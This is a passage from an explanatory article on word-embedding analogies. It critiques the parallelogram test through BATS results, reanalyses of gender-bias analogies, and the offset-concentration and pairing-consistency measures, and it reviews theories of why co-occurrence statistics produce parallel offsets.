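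For the search to return b\*, b\* must rank above a\* as well as b. In the worked example with unit vectors, *queen* ranked above *king* but below *woman*. For unit vectors, the target's dot product with b is 1 + a\* · b − a · b, and with a\* it is 1 + a\* · b − a · a\*. So b ranks above a\* exactly when a is more similar to a\* than to b. *Debug* is presumably closer to *debugging* than to *scream*, so the search tends to return *scream*. The words in most of the Google set's example pairs are similarly close, which would explain why Linzen got b so much more often than a\*.

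### The two scores by relation

Fournier and colleagues published both scores for six sets of static embeddings, averaged over the relations in each part of BATS. Two of the six, dict2vec and Numberbatch, add information from dictionaries or a database of general knowledge. The BERT and GPT-2 rows use only the input tables of those two transformers. Each cell gives the standard score and then the unrestricted score:

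| Embeddings | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | .686 / .099 | .158 / .005 | .198 / .203 | .063 / .006 |
| GloVe | .645 / .224 | .167 / .022 | .281 / .122 | .080 / .008 |
| dict2vec | .503 / .001 | .127 / .000 | .162 / .050 | .030 / .006 |
| Numberbatch | .360 / .226 | .060 / .029 | .056 / .066 | .004 / .006 |
| BERT input table | .568 / .018 | .288 / .229 | .041 / .073 | .002 / .015 |
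| GPT-2 input table | .119 / .019 | .359 / .248 | .014 / .050 | .003 / .011 |

The inflection column has the highest standard scores for most of the embeddings and also the largest losses. Word2Vec drops from 68.6% to 9.9%, and dict2vec from 50.3% to 0.1%. The algebra predicts this for pairs that are close together but have offsets that agree only moderately.

In seven cells the unrestricted score is higher than the standard one, even though allowing more candidates should make the search harder. Fournier and colleagues do not explain this, but it is probably because a\* is itself the right answer to some BATS questions, as Rogers and colleagues observed. For snow : white :: sugar : ?, the answer is *white*, but the standard test excludes that word, so it is certain to get the question wrong. The same thing happens with countries that share a language, and with animals that share a shelter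 or a word for their young.

Rogers and colleagues noticed this because of an odd drop in accuracy. Accuracy on the standard test was generally higher when a\* and b\* were more similar. With Word2Vec, it was 64.5% for questions where their cosine was between 0.8 and 0.9, but 12.5% where the cosine was above 0.9, the group that includes all the questions where a\* and b\* are the same word.

An unrestricted search can get these questions right without finding the relation. By the comparison of b and a\* above, it ranks *white* above *sugar* if *snow* is more similar to *sugar* than to *white*. In that case *snow* and *sugar* roughly cancel out in *sugar* + *white* − *snow*, leaving a vector close to *white*. So an unrestricted search, too, can give a high score to an answer that has little to do with the offset from a thing to its colour.

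### How close the answer is to b

If within-pair similarity dominates the score, accuracy should rise as b and b\* get closer. Rogers and colleagues tested this on the 98,000 questions in BATS by grouping them according to cos(b, b\*). These are standard scores:

| cos(b, b\*) | GloVe: share of questions | GloVe: accuracy | Word2Vec: share of questions | Word2Vec: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
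| 0 to 0.1 | 8.5% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 11.0% | 4.1% | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 13.1% | 7.1% | 11.6% | 1.7% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 14.0% | 12.1% | 15.0% | 1.9% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 15.9% | 17.3% | 16.5% | 6.3% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 14.0% | 29.7% | 18.0% | 27.2% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 10.1% | 56.2% | 18.4% | 57.8% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 10.3% | 77.3% | 9.7% | 78.1% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 3.1% | 85.5% | 1.3% | 83.5% |

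In over half of the Word2Vec questions, the cosine between b and b\* was below 0.5, and the search almost never solved these. Rogers and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured closeness by neighbour rank. With GloVe, accuracy was 53.3% when b was among the ten nearest neighbours of b\*, and 6.5% when it was more than about 90 places away.

The trend is striking, but it doesn't prove that closeness alone produces the correct answers, because the groups mix different kinds of relation. Inflected forms of a word are close together and also have the most parallel offsets in BATS, so some of the rise in accuracy could come from better offsets. Some closeness is also to be expected from the relation itself. Fournier and colleagues note, following Levy and Goldberg, that if being a capital is the main difference between *Paris* and *France*, the two words should be similar in other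 respects. A shared direction would make b and b\* close, but many other things would too.

In a small example, Rogers and colleagues tried to complete *marry* : *remarry* using ten example pairs, all verbs with the prefix *re-*. Only apply : reapply gave *remarry*. Acquire : reacquire gave *fiancée*, tell : retell gave *betrothed*, and most of the others gave *marries* or *marrying*. The closeness of b and b\* was the same throughout, so the different answers must have come from the offset. The offset varied enough between pairs that nine of the ten missed, some of them narrowly. With invest : reinvest, the target had a cosine of 0.59 with *marries* and 0.57 with *remarry*.

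### Do people exclude the question words too?

Linzen argues that excluding the question words may well improve a program's accuracy, but makes that accuracy weaker evidence about the geometry of the vectors. He concedes that anyone who understands the task would probably exclude them too. Nobody who is asked "man is to woman as king is to what?" answers "king". Nissim and colleagues note that analogies traditionally have four different terms, and that the original Google questions all expect a fourth word that is not in the question.

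I find this reply convincing. The rule is sensible for someone who wants a program that completes analogies. But researchers cite the score as evidence that the offset takes b to b\*, and part of the score comes from excluding b as a possible answer. People also don't seem to exclude every input word. They reject *king* because it doesn't fit the relation, and most would answer *white* to "snow is to white as sugar is to what?". The program excludes both words without checking whether they fit.

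The defence is right that a low unrestricted score doesn't prove the offsets are useless. Every vector has a cosine of 1 with itself, and an offset from a single example pair is noisy. Two offsets with a cosine of 0.3 would fail the 60-degree rule, even though random directions in hundreds of dimensions have cosines close to 0. A fairer check is to exclude the input words from both the analogy search and the nearest-neighbour search, as Linzen did. He recommended reporting the nearest-neighbour baseline alongside the score, and possibly the baseline that ignores a.

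### Doctor and nurse

The rule has done the most damage in research on social bias, where the fourth word could reasonably repeat one of the others. "Man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" is one of the best-known examples of a sexist analogy in word vectors. Nissim and colleagues reran it and two similar queries on the Google News vectors:

| Query | Question words barred | Question words allowed |
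|---|---|---|
| man : doctor :: woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor :: she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer :: woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

*Nurse* comes from the query with *he* and *she*, not the one with *man* and *woman*. In all three cases, the search returns the original occupation if the program allows it. The standard code excludes that word, so its failure to return "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor" is not evidence of bias. The 2016 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues that made the *homemaker* example famous also introduced a different formula, which scores pairs of words by the direction between them. It gives a word paired with itself a score of zero, so it almost never returns *doctor* either.

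Getting *doctor* back doesn't show that the vectors are unbiased, though, because even quite biased vectors could return it. By the comparison of b and a\* above, *doctor* ranks above *woman* as long as *man* is more similar to *woman* than to *doctor*. It will usually rank above every other word too, for the same reason that b came first in 93% of Linzen's cases. Nissim and colleagues say that word vectors do encode human biases, and cite other methods as better ways to find them.

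Other examples from Nissim and colleagues show how much the answer depends on choices that readers rarely see. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched only the 50,000 most frequent words, which excluded *gynecologist* at number 51,839. Nissim and colleagues varied the size of the vocabulary and a limit on the distance between the two words in a pair. The formula's answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" changed between *doctors*, *nurse*, *midwife*, *gynecologist* and even *woman*. The relation in the query is also ambiguous, because *gynecologist* could be the female counterpart of a male doctor or a doctor whose patients are women. When Nissim and colleagues asked for the word that is to *dog* as *doctor* is to *man*, the unrestricted search returned *veterinarian*, which fits the second reading.

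Researchers can also pick an answer from further down the list. In 2019 Manzini and colleagues published a paper whose title included the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". Nissim and colleagues found that the team had accidentally run the query the other way round, so the vectors had linked *caucasian* with *criminal* and *black* with *police*. Manzini's team confirmed this. A corrected version used new queries. In five of its six examples, the search would have returned a question word ahead of the reported answer, and in three, the reported answer came from lower in the top ten rather than first place.

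## Can offsets be parallel when the relation is not encoded?

Country-to-capital offsets can have an average cosine of about 0.3, or much higher, even when nothing in the vectors connects a particular country to its own capital. An average of about 0.3, like the one for inflections in the Google News vectors, therefore does not by itself show that the vectors encode the relation.

Offsets can be parallel without the relation being encoded because word vectors form groups. Country names occur in similar contexts, so their vectors lie in one region, and the names of capitals lie in another. Every offset from a country to a capital therefore points in roughly the same direction, whether it runs from *France* to *Paris* or from *France* to *Beijing*.

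### Two groups with arbitrary pairs

A made-up embedding space shows how large the effect can be. Each country's vector is the centre of the country group plus a deviation unique to that country, and each capital's vector is the centre of the capital group plus its own deviation. The two centres are a distance s apart. Every deviation has length 1 and is orthogonal to both centres and to every other deviation, so *Paris* is no closer to *France* than *Beijing* is.

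The offset from any country to any capital has three parts: the step of length s between the centres, plus the capital's deviation, minus the country's deviation. These are at right angles, so the squared length of the offset is s² + 1 + 1. Two offsets with no word in common share only the step between the centres, so their dot product is s². Their cosine is therefore

s² / (s² + 2)

| Distance between the groups (s) | Cosine between offsets |
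|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.89 |

The cosines are the same for correct and wrong pairs. At s = 1, the cosine for two arbitrary pairs already matches the cosine for inflections in the Google News vectors.

The parallelogram test would do badly in this space. For France : Paris :: China : ?, the country centre cancels out, and the target is the capital centre plus the deviations of *China* and *Paris*, minus that of *France*. Every capital except *Paris* is equally close to this target, so with *Paris* barred the search can do no better than chance among the other capitals. But if each country's deviation is even slightly similar to its own capital's, *Beijing* is the closest of them. The offset then moves the target to the right group, and the similarity between b and b\* determines which member the search returns.

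### Grouping does not explain pairing

Schluter based a theoretical objection on this distinction. Training on contexts should put *Frenchman*, *Spaniard* and *Dane* near each other, and likewise *French*, *Spanish* and *Danish*. But she saw no reason why the offset from *Danish* to *Dane* should match the offset from *French* to *Frenchman*. She imagined swapping the nationality nouns' vectors with one another. The average similarity within the group would stay the same, but the analogies would break. She concluded that, until training methods build in the assumption of parallel offsets, analogies succeed more or less by chance.

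The argument shows that a good score on word similarity does not imply parallel offsets, but it doesn't show that training leaves the pairing to chance. If *Dane* and *Frenchman* exchanged vectors, a Word2Vec model would start to predict *Paris* as a word that appears near *Dane*, and its predictions would get worse. Training therefore constrains which vector belongs to which word, even though average similarity within a group does not. Whether this constraint is strong enough to make the offsets of matched pairs parallel has to be measured.

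Schluter's warning about plots is harder to dismiss. Researchers often illustrate analogies with principal component analysis (PCA), plotting words along the two directions in which a set of points varies most. If they apply PCA only to the two groups being compared, the plot will show near-parallel lines as long as the groups are separate. If they apply it to the whole vocabulary, truly parallel offsets may disappear, because they can be perpendicular to the plane of the plot.

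A two-dimensional plot of the invented space makes the offsets look much more parallel than they are. With 30 countries, 30 capitals and s = 1, the first axis separates the two groups by about 1. Along any second axis, the 60 points have a standard deviation of only about 0.13, because each word deviates in its own direction and the plot captures almost none of that deviation. The average cosine between the lines joining the pairs is about 0.97 in the plot but 0.33 in the full space, and the pairs are still arbitrary.

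### Offset concentration and pairing consistency

Rogers and colleagues noticed that correct and incorrect analogies can have similar offset cosines, but they examined only one example. Fournier and colleagues later developed two measures based on this comparison.

Offset concentration is the average cosine between the offsets in one relation. For N word pairs, with each offset oᵢ scaled to unit length, it is

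OCS = (1 / (N(N − 1))) · Σ oᵢ · oⱼ, summed over all i ≠ j

This measure is 1 if all the offsets point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. In the invented space it is s² / (s² + 2), so it can be high even for arbitrary pairs when s is large.

Pairing consistency compares the real pairs with the same words wrongly matched. Fournier and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Compute the cosine between every two offsets in the relation. With 50 pairs, this gives 1,225 cosines.
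2. Keep the start words in place and shuffle the end words, avoiding true pairs, so that *France* might go with *Ottawa* and *China* with *Paris*.
3. Compute the same cosines for the shuffled pairs.
4. Measure how well the size of a cosine separates the true set from the shuffled set.
5. Repeat with 50 shuffled sets and average the results.

The measure in step 4 is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. It equals the probability that a cosine picked at random from the true set is higher than one picked at random from the shuffled set, with ties counting as half. For example, if the true cosines were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the shuffled ones 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the true cosine would be higher in seven of the nine possible comparisons, an AUC of 0.78. As a formula, with O for the true offsets and O′ for a shuffled set, the score is

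PCS = (1/50) · Σ AUC(sim(O), sim(O′)), summed over the 50 shuffled sets

A pairing consistency of 1 means every true cosine is higher than every shuffled one. At 0.5 the two sets are indistinguishable, and below 0.5 the true offsets are less parallel than the shuffled ones. Shuffling doesn't move either group of words, so the distance between the groups raises the true and shuffled cosines alike. In the invented space, pairing consistency is 0.5 for every value of s.

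### Word2Vec and its controls

Fournier and colleagues applied both measures to the Google News vectors on BATS. They also built artificial relations with no real pairing, ten versions of each kind, by shuffling the end words within a relation, taking the start and end words from different relations, or replacing one side with random words:

| Pairs | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
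|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pairing consistency** | | | | |
| Real pairs | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |
| **Offset concentration** | | | | |
| Real pairs | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| Shuffled within the relation | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| End words from another relation of the same type | 0.147 | 0.120 | 0.260 | 0.093 |
| End words from a relation of another type | 0.175 | 0.173 | 0.223 | 0.134 |
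| Random start words | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.204 | 0.069 |
| Random end words | 0.063 | 0.060 | 0.137 | 0.059 |

Pairs with random words on both sides had an offset concentration of 0.000. All the other controls were above zero, and inflections were the only category in which the real pairs had a higher concentration than every control. The encyclopedic pairs were less concentrated than pairs that joined the start words of one encyclopedic relation to the end words of another (0.198 against 0.260), and slightly less concentrated than pairs with random start words.

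The formula for the invented space may explain why mismatched relations do so well. Singular nouns and their plurals occur in similar contexts, so the distance between the two groups is small. Singular nouns and past-tense verbs are probably further apart, which makes s larger and the offsets more parallel. Fournier and colleagues suggest the same explanation as a possibility. Pairing one coherent group with random words is enough to make the offsets somewhat parallel, because the random words also have an average position, and any group of similar words is likely to be some distance from it.

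Shuffling shows how much of the concentration depends on the correct pairing. For inflections, 38% of the concentration remains after shuffling (0.111 of 0.295), compared with 86% for encyclopedic relations (0.170 of 0.198). Most of the agreement between the encyclopedic offsets therefore comes from the positions of the groups. This fits their pairing consistency of 0.559: a true cosine is higher than a shuffled one only about 56% of the time.

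But the average could hide large differences between relations. The encyclopedic type includes both capitals, on which the standard test does well, and relations such as animal and shelter, on which it almost always fails. An average of 0.559 could come from strong consistency for capitals and none for most of the other relations.

Pairing consistency on the controls stayed between 0.499 and 0.501, as expected when there is no correct pairing to find. The real pairs averaged above 0.5 in all four types.

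### Six sets of embeddings

Fournier and colleagues then ran both measures on the six static embeddings whose standard and unrestricted scores appeared in the previous section. Each cell gives offset concentration and then pairing consistency:

| Embeddings | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | .295 / .851 | .156 / .679 | .198 / .559 | .031 / .539 |
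| GloVe | .345 / .860 | .237 / .710 | .255 / .623 | .004 / .550 |
| dict2vec | .099 / .700 | .079 / .630 | .213 / .628 | .024 / .534 |
| Numberbatch | .357 / .924 | .224 / .805 | .251 / .674 | .034 / .552 |
| BERT input table | .217 / .821 | .178 / .632 | .151 / .569 | .016 / .517 |
| GPT-2 input table | .097 / .651 | .270 / .732 | .071 / .513 | .011 / .508 |

Numberbatch had the highest pairing consistency in all four types, but its standard scores were among the lowest of the six. This may be because the two tests involve different competitors. The parallelogram test ranks b\* against the whole vocabulary, so a few close synonyms of b or b\* can rank above it, whereas pairing consistency uses only the words in the relation. Numberbatch also draws on a database of general knowledge, so its result is not evidence that text alone produces offsets this regular.

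Pairing consistency also ranks the relations differently from the standard score. Word2Vec and GloVe have higher standard scores on encyclopedic relations than on derivation, but derivation has higher pairing consistency in all six embeddings, although by only 0.002 in dict2vec. Fournier and colleagues think the higher encyclopedic test scores are probably an artefact of coherent groups. They support this by saying that encyclopedic offsets are more concentrated overall than derivational ones but less consistent, which is true of four of the six embeddings but not of BERT and GPT-2.

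The BERT and GPT-2 rows cover only the input tables of these two early transformers, so they are not evidence about either model's hidden states, and they are now mainly of historical interest. BERT's table was almost as consistent as Word2Vec on inflections (0.821). GPT-2's table was the only one of the six that was more consistent on derivation than on inflection, and its consistency on the two semantic types was barely above 0.5. It also had the highest standard score on derivation, although Numberbatch was more consistent there.

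### A faulty test and a weak regularity

Fournier and colleagues conclude that earlier critics had not separated the question of whether the vectors encode relations as directions from the question of whether the parallelogram test can detect this. They answer yes to the first and no to the second. The test mixes the agreement between offsets with within-pair similarity, and even the agreement between offsets is partly an effect of grouping. They recommend that researchers stop using the test and evaluate pairing consistency directly. At least for word forms, their results also count against Schluter's view that successful analogies are largely accidental.

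The regularity is weak, though, since an average cosine of 0.295 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. Lexicographic relations may not show even a weak regularity, as their consistency scores run from 0.508 to 0.552.

Another common way of reporting alignment makes the same offsets look better. A researcher can average the offsets in a relation and measure each one's cosine with that average. Fournier and colleagues show in an appendix that the mean of these cosines is

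√(1/N + ((N − 1)/N) · OCS)

For 50 pairs with an offset concentration of 0.295, the average cosine between an offset and the mean offset is 0.56. For 50 unrelated offsets it is 0.14 instead of 0, because each offset is included in the mean. This cosine therefore also needs a baseline, or a mean that leaves out the pair being tested.

### What pairing consistency can miss

Pairing consistency solves the problem of distance between groups, but it does not remove within-pair similarity. Suppose that in the invented space each country's deviation has a cosine r with its own capital's deviation and is still at right angles to all the others. The correct offsets become shorter, because part of the two deviations cancels, and their cosine rises to

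s² / (s² + 2 − 2r)

With s = 1 and r = 0.5, the cosine is 0.50 for correct pairs and at most 0.33 for shuffled ones, so pairing consistency is 1. Fournier and colleagues also found, in real vectors, that relations with greater within-pair similarity had higher pairing consistency.

Some of that similarity is part of the relation itself, and similarity alone doesn't raise pairing consistency, which would stay close to 0.5 with s = 0. But pairing consistency depends only on the order of the cosines, so it can be perfect even when the effect is tiny. With r = 0.05, the correct pairs have a cosine of 0.345 and the shuffled ones at most 0.333, yet pairing consistency is still 1. A high value should therefore be reported with the offset concentration, and preferably with the concentration of the shuffled pairs too.

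Above-chance consistency may also reflect a coarser pattern than the relation in question. In an example with five continents of ten countries each, all the words for a continent share an extra component of length 1, at right angles to everything else, and countries are matched with capitals arbitrarily within each continent. *France* is as close to *Madrid* as to *Paris*. Shuffling usually pairs a European country with a capital on another continent, which adds the difference between the two continents' components to the offset and generally makes the shuffled offsets less parallel. With s = 1, pairing consistency is about 0.75. A stricter control would shuffle capitals only within a continent, which would bring the score back to 0.5 here.

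### Later uses

For some purposes, how the words are paired hardly matters. Sociologists use word vectors to build axes such as clean to dirty from lists of opposed words, and then place other words along them. Cultural Cartography's software tutorial *Juxtaposing “Anchor” Terms* checks such lists with PairDir, a measure from Boutyline and Johnston (2023). Much like offset concentration, PairDir measures how parallel the offsets in a list are. Boutyline and Johnston report that it "consistently outperforms other reliability metrics in explaining axis accuracy". Such an axis only has to separate clean words from dirty ones, so it makes little difference whether *immaculate* is paired with *filthy* or with *dirt*. A capital-of direction has to map each country to its own capital, so concentration is a much poorer guide there.

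Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, applied pairing consistency to speech rather than words, testing models that learn from unlabelled recordings. The vocal folds vibrate for *d* but not for *t*, so adding *d* − *t* to *p* should give *b*. An analogy passes their main test if the predicted vector is closer to *b* than a random other sound is, but not as close as another recording of *b*. On a set of English recordings, 94% of the analogies passed in the last layer of HuBERT and 92% in the last layer of WavLM, while wav2vec 2.0 peaked at 61% in a middle layer.

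Within-pair similarity could account for part of this success. *P* and *d* each differ from *b* in a single respect, so a sum that contains both is likely to be closer to *b* than a random sound is. In a secondary analysis, Choi and colleagues computed pairing consistency from the average vector of each sound. The speech models again scored higher than standard acoustic features, but their scores varied less from layer to layer and usually peaked in the middle layers, without the jump at the last layer. Choi and colleagues left this discrepancy for future work, so it is unclear how much of the last-layer peak reflects more regular offsets.

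They used pairing consistency as a secondary measure because shuffling needs several pairs with the same difference, and a language has far fewer sounds than words. Requiring several such pairs would have cut their English analogy sets from 236 to 36, and their sets from 95 other languages from 468 to 112, leaving too few to compare vowels with consonants.

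## Why would text statistics produce parallelograms?

Word2Vec and GloVe learn only from which words occur near each other. Yet, at least for word forms, the offsets within correctly matched pairs are more parallel than when the same words are mismatched. An explanation therefore has to start from the co-occurrence counts and how the two programs compress them.

### From constant ratios to equal offsets

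Skip-gram, the version of Word2Vec that most of the theory covers, learns two vectors for each word. The word vector represents it at the centre of a window of text, and the context vector represents it as a neighbour. Analogy tests use the word vectors. For every pair of neighbours in the text, the program also draws k random pairs and learns to tell the real pair from the random ones. Levy and Goldberg proved in a second 2014 paper that this training reaches its optimum when, for every word w and context word c,

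w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

On the left, w is a word vector and c is a context vector. GloVe is trained to fit a similar equation, whose right side is the logarithm of the co-occurrence count minus a learned correction for each of the two words.

A PMI table has a row for every word, a column for every context word and a PMI value in each cell. Both programs approximately factorise this table, finding two much narrower tables whose product is close to it. The product cannot match the table exactly, because a few hundred numbers per word cannot reproduce tens of thousands of columns. GloVe's link to the table is looser because its corrections also need not match the word frequencies in PMI.

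Pennington and colleagues suggested why such a table might contain analogies. Suppose that for every context word x,

p(x | king) / p(x | queen) = p(x | man) / p(x | woman)

*He* might turn up four times as often near *king* as near *queen*, and also four times as often near *man* as near *woman*. *Crown* might be equally common near *king* and *queen*, and equally rare near *man* and *woman*, so that both of its ratios are 1. If the equation holds for every context word, equal offsets follow:

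1. PMI(w, x) equals log p(x | w) − log p(x). Taking logarithms of the equation therefore gives PMI(king, x) − PMI(queen, x) = PMI(man, x) − PMI(woman, x), because log p(x) cancels.
2. Replacing each PMI value with its dot product, and cancelling log k, gives (king − queen) · x = (man − woman) · x, where x is now a context vector.
3. This holds for every context vector. If the context vectors span the whole space, only equal offsets can satisfy it, so king − queen = man − woman.

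The first step needs no neural network, which helps explain why Levy and Goldberg found similar regularities in plain PMI counts. But the argument does not show why the ratios should be constant in real text, or whether the offsets stay equal when the ratios vary and the program compresses the table into a few hundred dimensions.

### A random walk through topics

*RAND-WALK* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2015) addresses this question with a model of how text is generated. Each position in the text has a hidden topic vector, and the probability of a word appearing there is proportional to the exponential of the dot product of the word's vector and the topic vector. The topic changes slowly, so neighbouring words come from nearly the same topic. Words whose vectors point in similar directions therefore tend to occur together, and the dot product of two word vectors tracks their PMI.

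*Understanding Composition of Word Embeddings via Tensor Decomposition* (2019) restates the assumptions behind this. It assumes that the topic vector covers the sphere evenly over a long text, and that each word vector points in a random direction, with a length that varies within a limit. Arora and colleagues call the even spread of word vectors their most important assumption. Under these assumptions, they show that small departures from constant ratios have little effect on the parallelograms.

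Later papers disputed the model's assumptions. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) cited 2017 experiments in which skip-gram vectors were not evenly spread. *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) objected that the model gives a word the same vector as a target and as context. That would require a PMI table with no negative eigenvalues (an eigenvalue measures how strongly one independent pattern contributes to a table), and real corpora do not produce such tables. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) added that perfect symmetry would make the table's eigenvalues identical, but those from Wikipedia vary widely.

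A more basic gap is that the model doesn't explain why analogies exist. If words point in random directions, nothing makes *king* − *queen* match *man* − *woman*, so the constant ratios need a separate explanation.

### An exact condition

Ethayarajh and colleagues asked which co-occurrence statistics would give exact parallelograms, without assuming a story about how text arises. They defined the co-occurrence shifted PMI of two words as

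csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y)

A set of word pairs then has a single shared offset, according to their theorem, if and only if three conditions hold. For man : woman :: king : queen, they are:

- csPMI(man, woman) = csPMI(king, queen)
- csPMI(man, king) = csPMI(woman, queen)
- the four words' rows in the factorised table lie in one plane.

The quantity looks arbitrary until one connects it with distance. If the factorisation is exact and each context vector is λ times the word vector, then

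λ |x − y|² = PMI(x, x) + PMI(y, y) − 2 PMI(x, y)

The right-hand side simplifies to log p(x | x) + log p(y | y) − csPMI(x, y), where p(x | x) is the probability of finding a word near another copy of itself. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume this probability is the same for every word in the analogy. Under this assumption, csPMI depends only on the distance between two word vectors, and the first two conditions require opposite sides of the parallelogram to have equal lengths.

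The conditions are necessary for a parallelogram but not sufficient. Take a at (0, 0), a\* at (3, 1), b at (1, 1) and b\* at (4, 0). All four points lie in a plane, the points in each pair are √10 apart, and a is as far from b as a\* is from b\*. But the offsets are (3, 1) and (3, −1), which are not parallel. The theorem needs a further condition to exclude such crossed shapes.

Its assumptions are also demanding. On Wikipedia, a word's frequency correlated at 0.825 with how often it occurred near itself, counting only words that did so at all, which only roughly supports the assumption about self-co-occurrence. In skip-gram vectors, csPMI correlated with negative squared distance at above 0.50, which Ethayarajh and colleagues call moderately strong. They argue that exact factorisation is unnecessary in practice, partly because the search needs only the nearest word, not an exact match. Fournier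 and Dunbar doubt the condition that the words lie in a plane, since real offsets are closer to perpendicular than to parallel.

The theorem is best read as a restatement of the parallelogram in terms of co-occurrence statistics. It does not explain why *king* and *queen* should have the same csPMI as *man* and *woman*.

### Paraphrases

Allen and Hospedales explain the parallelograms in terms of meaning. Building on a 2017 idea from Gittens and colleagues, they say that one set of words paraphrases another if both sets predict the same surrounding words. On this view, the analogy holds because the same kind of words appear around *king* and *woman* together as around *man* and *queen* together.

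The link to vector addition comes from probability. If two words u and v are independent, and also independent given each context word c, then by Bayes' rule

log [p(c | u, v) / p(c)] = PMI(u, c) + PMI(v, c)

Applying this to both sets, and assuming they are perfect paraphrases, gives PMI(king, c) + PMI(woman, c) = PMI(man, c) + PMI(queen, c) for every context word c. Rearranging gives the parallelogram among the rows of the PMI table, and factorising the table carries it over to the word vectors. The log k terms cancel because each side has two words.

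Real words are not independent, so Allen and Hospedales keep explicit error terms in their equation. The paraphrase error measures how differently the two word sets predict the context. The other terms measure dependence within each set, and may partly cancel because both sides of the equation have terms of the same form. If the errors can be any size, the equation holds for any four words, so it explains analogies only if the paraphrase error is particularly small for real analogies.

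Fournier and Dunbar tested this on text8, a sample of 100 million characters from Wikipedia, using skip-gram vectors trained with settings chosen to stay close to a direct PMI factorisation. The first part of the argument held up moderately well, with vectors calculated from the PMI table having an average correlation of 0.643 with the trained ones, but the paraphrases did much worse.

Only 16% of the word sets that the theory needs for BATS, such as {king, woman}, ever occurred together in a five-word window. For the rest, the paraphrase error is undefined in this corpus. Yet vectors trained on the same text with the same window solved about as many BATS analogies as expected. When both sets did occur, Fournier and Dunbar ranked all 100 million pairs of the 10,000 most frequent words by how well they paraphrased the first set. In 29 of the 30 BATS relations they report, the true paraphrase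 had an average rank worse than one million.

A rank of several million out of 100 million is still better than chance, so the sets have something in common, but far too little to pick out *queen*. The dependence errors were also three to nine times as large as the paraphrase error, so they did not cancel as Allen and Hospedales had hoped.

Allen and Hospedales could reply that their theorem concerns true probabilities, which a small corpus estimates badly, and they did assume a corpus and window large enough for every word set to occur. But the vectors were trained only on this corpus, so a count of how often *king* and *woman* occur together cannot explain why their analogies worked.

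### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues derive the constant ratios from a simpler assumption. In their model, each word is a list of d yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and female, each written as +1 or −1. Every combination of attributes is a word, so there are 2^d words. Each attribute changes how often two words occur together, independently of the others.

In the simplest case, an attribute of strength s multiplies the co-occurrence of two words by 1 + s if they have the same value and by 1 − s if they have different values. The table below gives royalty a strength of 0.5 and gender a strength of 0.2:

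| Words | Royalty factor | Gender factor | Co-occurrence relative to chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king, queen | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| man, woman | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| king, man | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.51 |
| queen, woman | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.51 |
| king, woman | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.92 |
| queen, man | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.92 |

Taking the logarithm turns the product of factors into a sum. The contribution of each attribute is then

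log(factor) = δ + γab, with γ = ½ log[(1 + s) / (1 − s)] and δ = ½ log(1 − s²)

Here a and b are the two words' values of the attribute, each +1 or −1. γ is 0.549 for royalty and 0.203 for gender, and the two δ terms add up to −0.164. The PMI of *king* and *queen* is therefore −0.164 + 0.549 − 0.203 = 0.182, as in the table.

Apart from the constant, this is a dot product. Each word's coordinate for an attribute is the square root of γ, with a plus or minus sign:

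| Word | Royalty | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| man | −0.74 | −0.45 |
| woman | −0.74 | +0.45 |
| king | +0.74 | −0.45 |
| queen | +0.74 | +0.45 |

The constant is the same for every pair of words, so it has no effect on offsets. *King* − *man* + *woman* is exactly (0.74, 0.45), the position of *queen*. All four vectors also have the same length, so scaling them to unit length does not break this equality as it did in the worked example at the start.

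With d attributes, the PMI table is a sum of one pattern per attribute plus a constant, so its rank (the number of independent patterns needed to rebuild it) is at most d + 1. For eight attributes, the table has 256 rows and a rank of at most 9. Rare attributes add a term that depends on one word at a time, but the rank is still at most d + 1. If the attribute lists of four words form a parallelogram, their vectors form an exact parallelogram too, however strong or weak the attributes are.

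### Why the logarithm matters

Researchers can also factorise the raw ratios in the table's fourth column instead of their logarithms. The ratio for two words is a product, (1 + 0.5ab) × (1 + 0.2a′b′), where a and b are the words' royalty values and a′ and b′ are their gender values. Multiplying it out produces an extra term, 0.1aa′bb′, which gives each word another coordinate. This coordinate is +0.32 if the word's royalty and gender values agree, as for *queen* and *man*, and −0.32 if they disagree.

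The extra coordinate breaks the parallelogram. Its value is −0.95 for the target, *king* − *man* + *woman*, but +0.32 for *queen*. The target is then 1.26 from *queen* and 1.10 from *king*, so the unrestricted search returns *king*. Without the extra coordinate, the parallelogram is exact.

Keeping fewer dimensions can therefore help with raw ratios, as long as the dropped dimensions represent products of attributes. When attributes differ widely in strength, a product of two strong attributes can outrank a weak attribute, and then no number of dimensions keeps every attribute and drops every product. This problem does not arise with PMI, which has no product terms.

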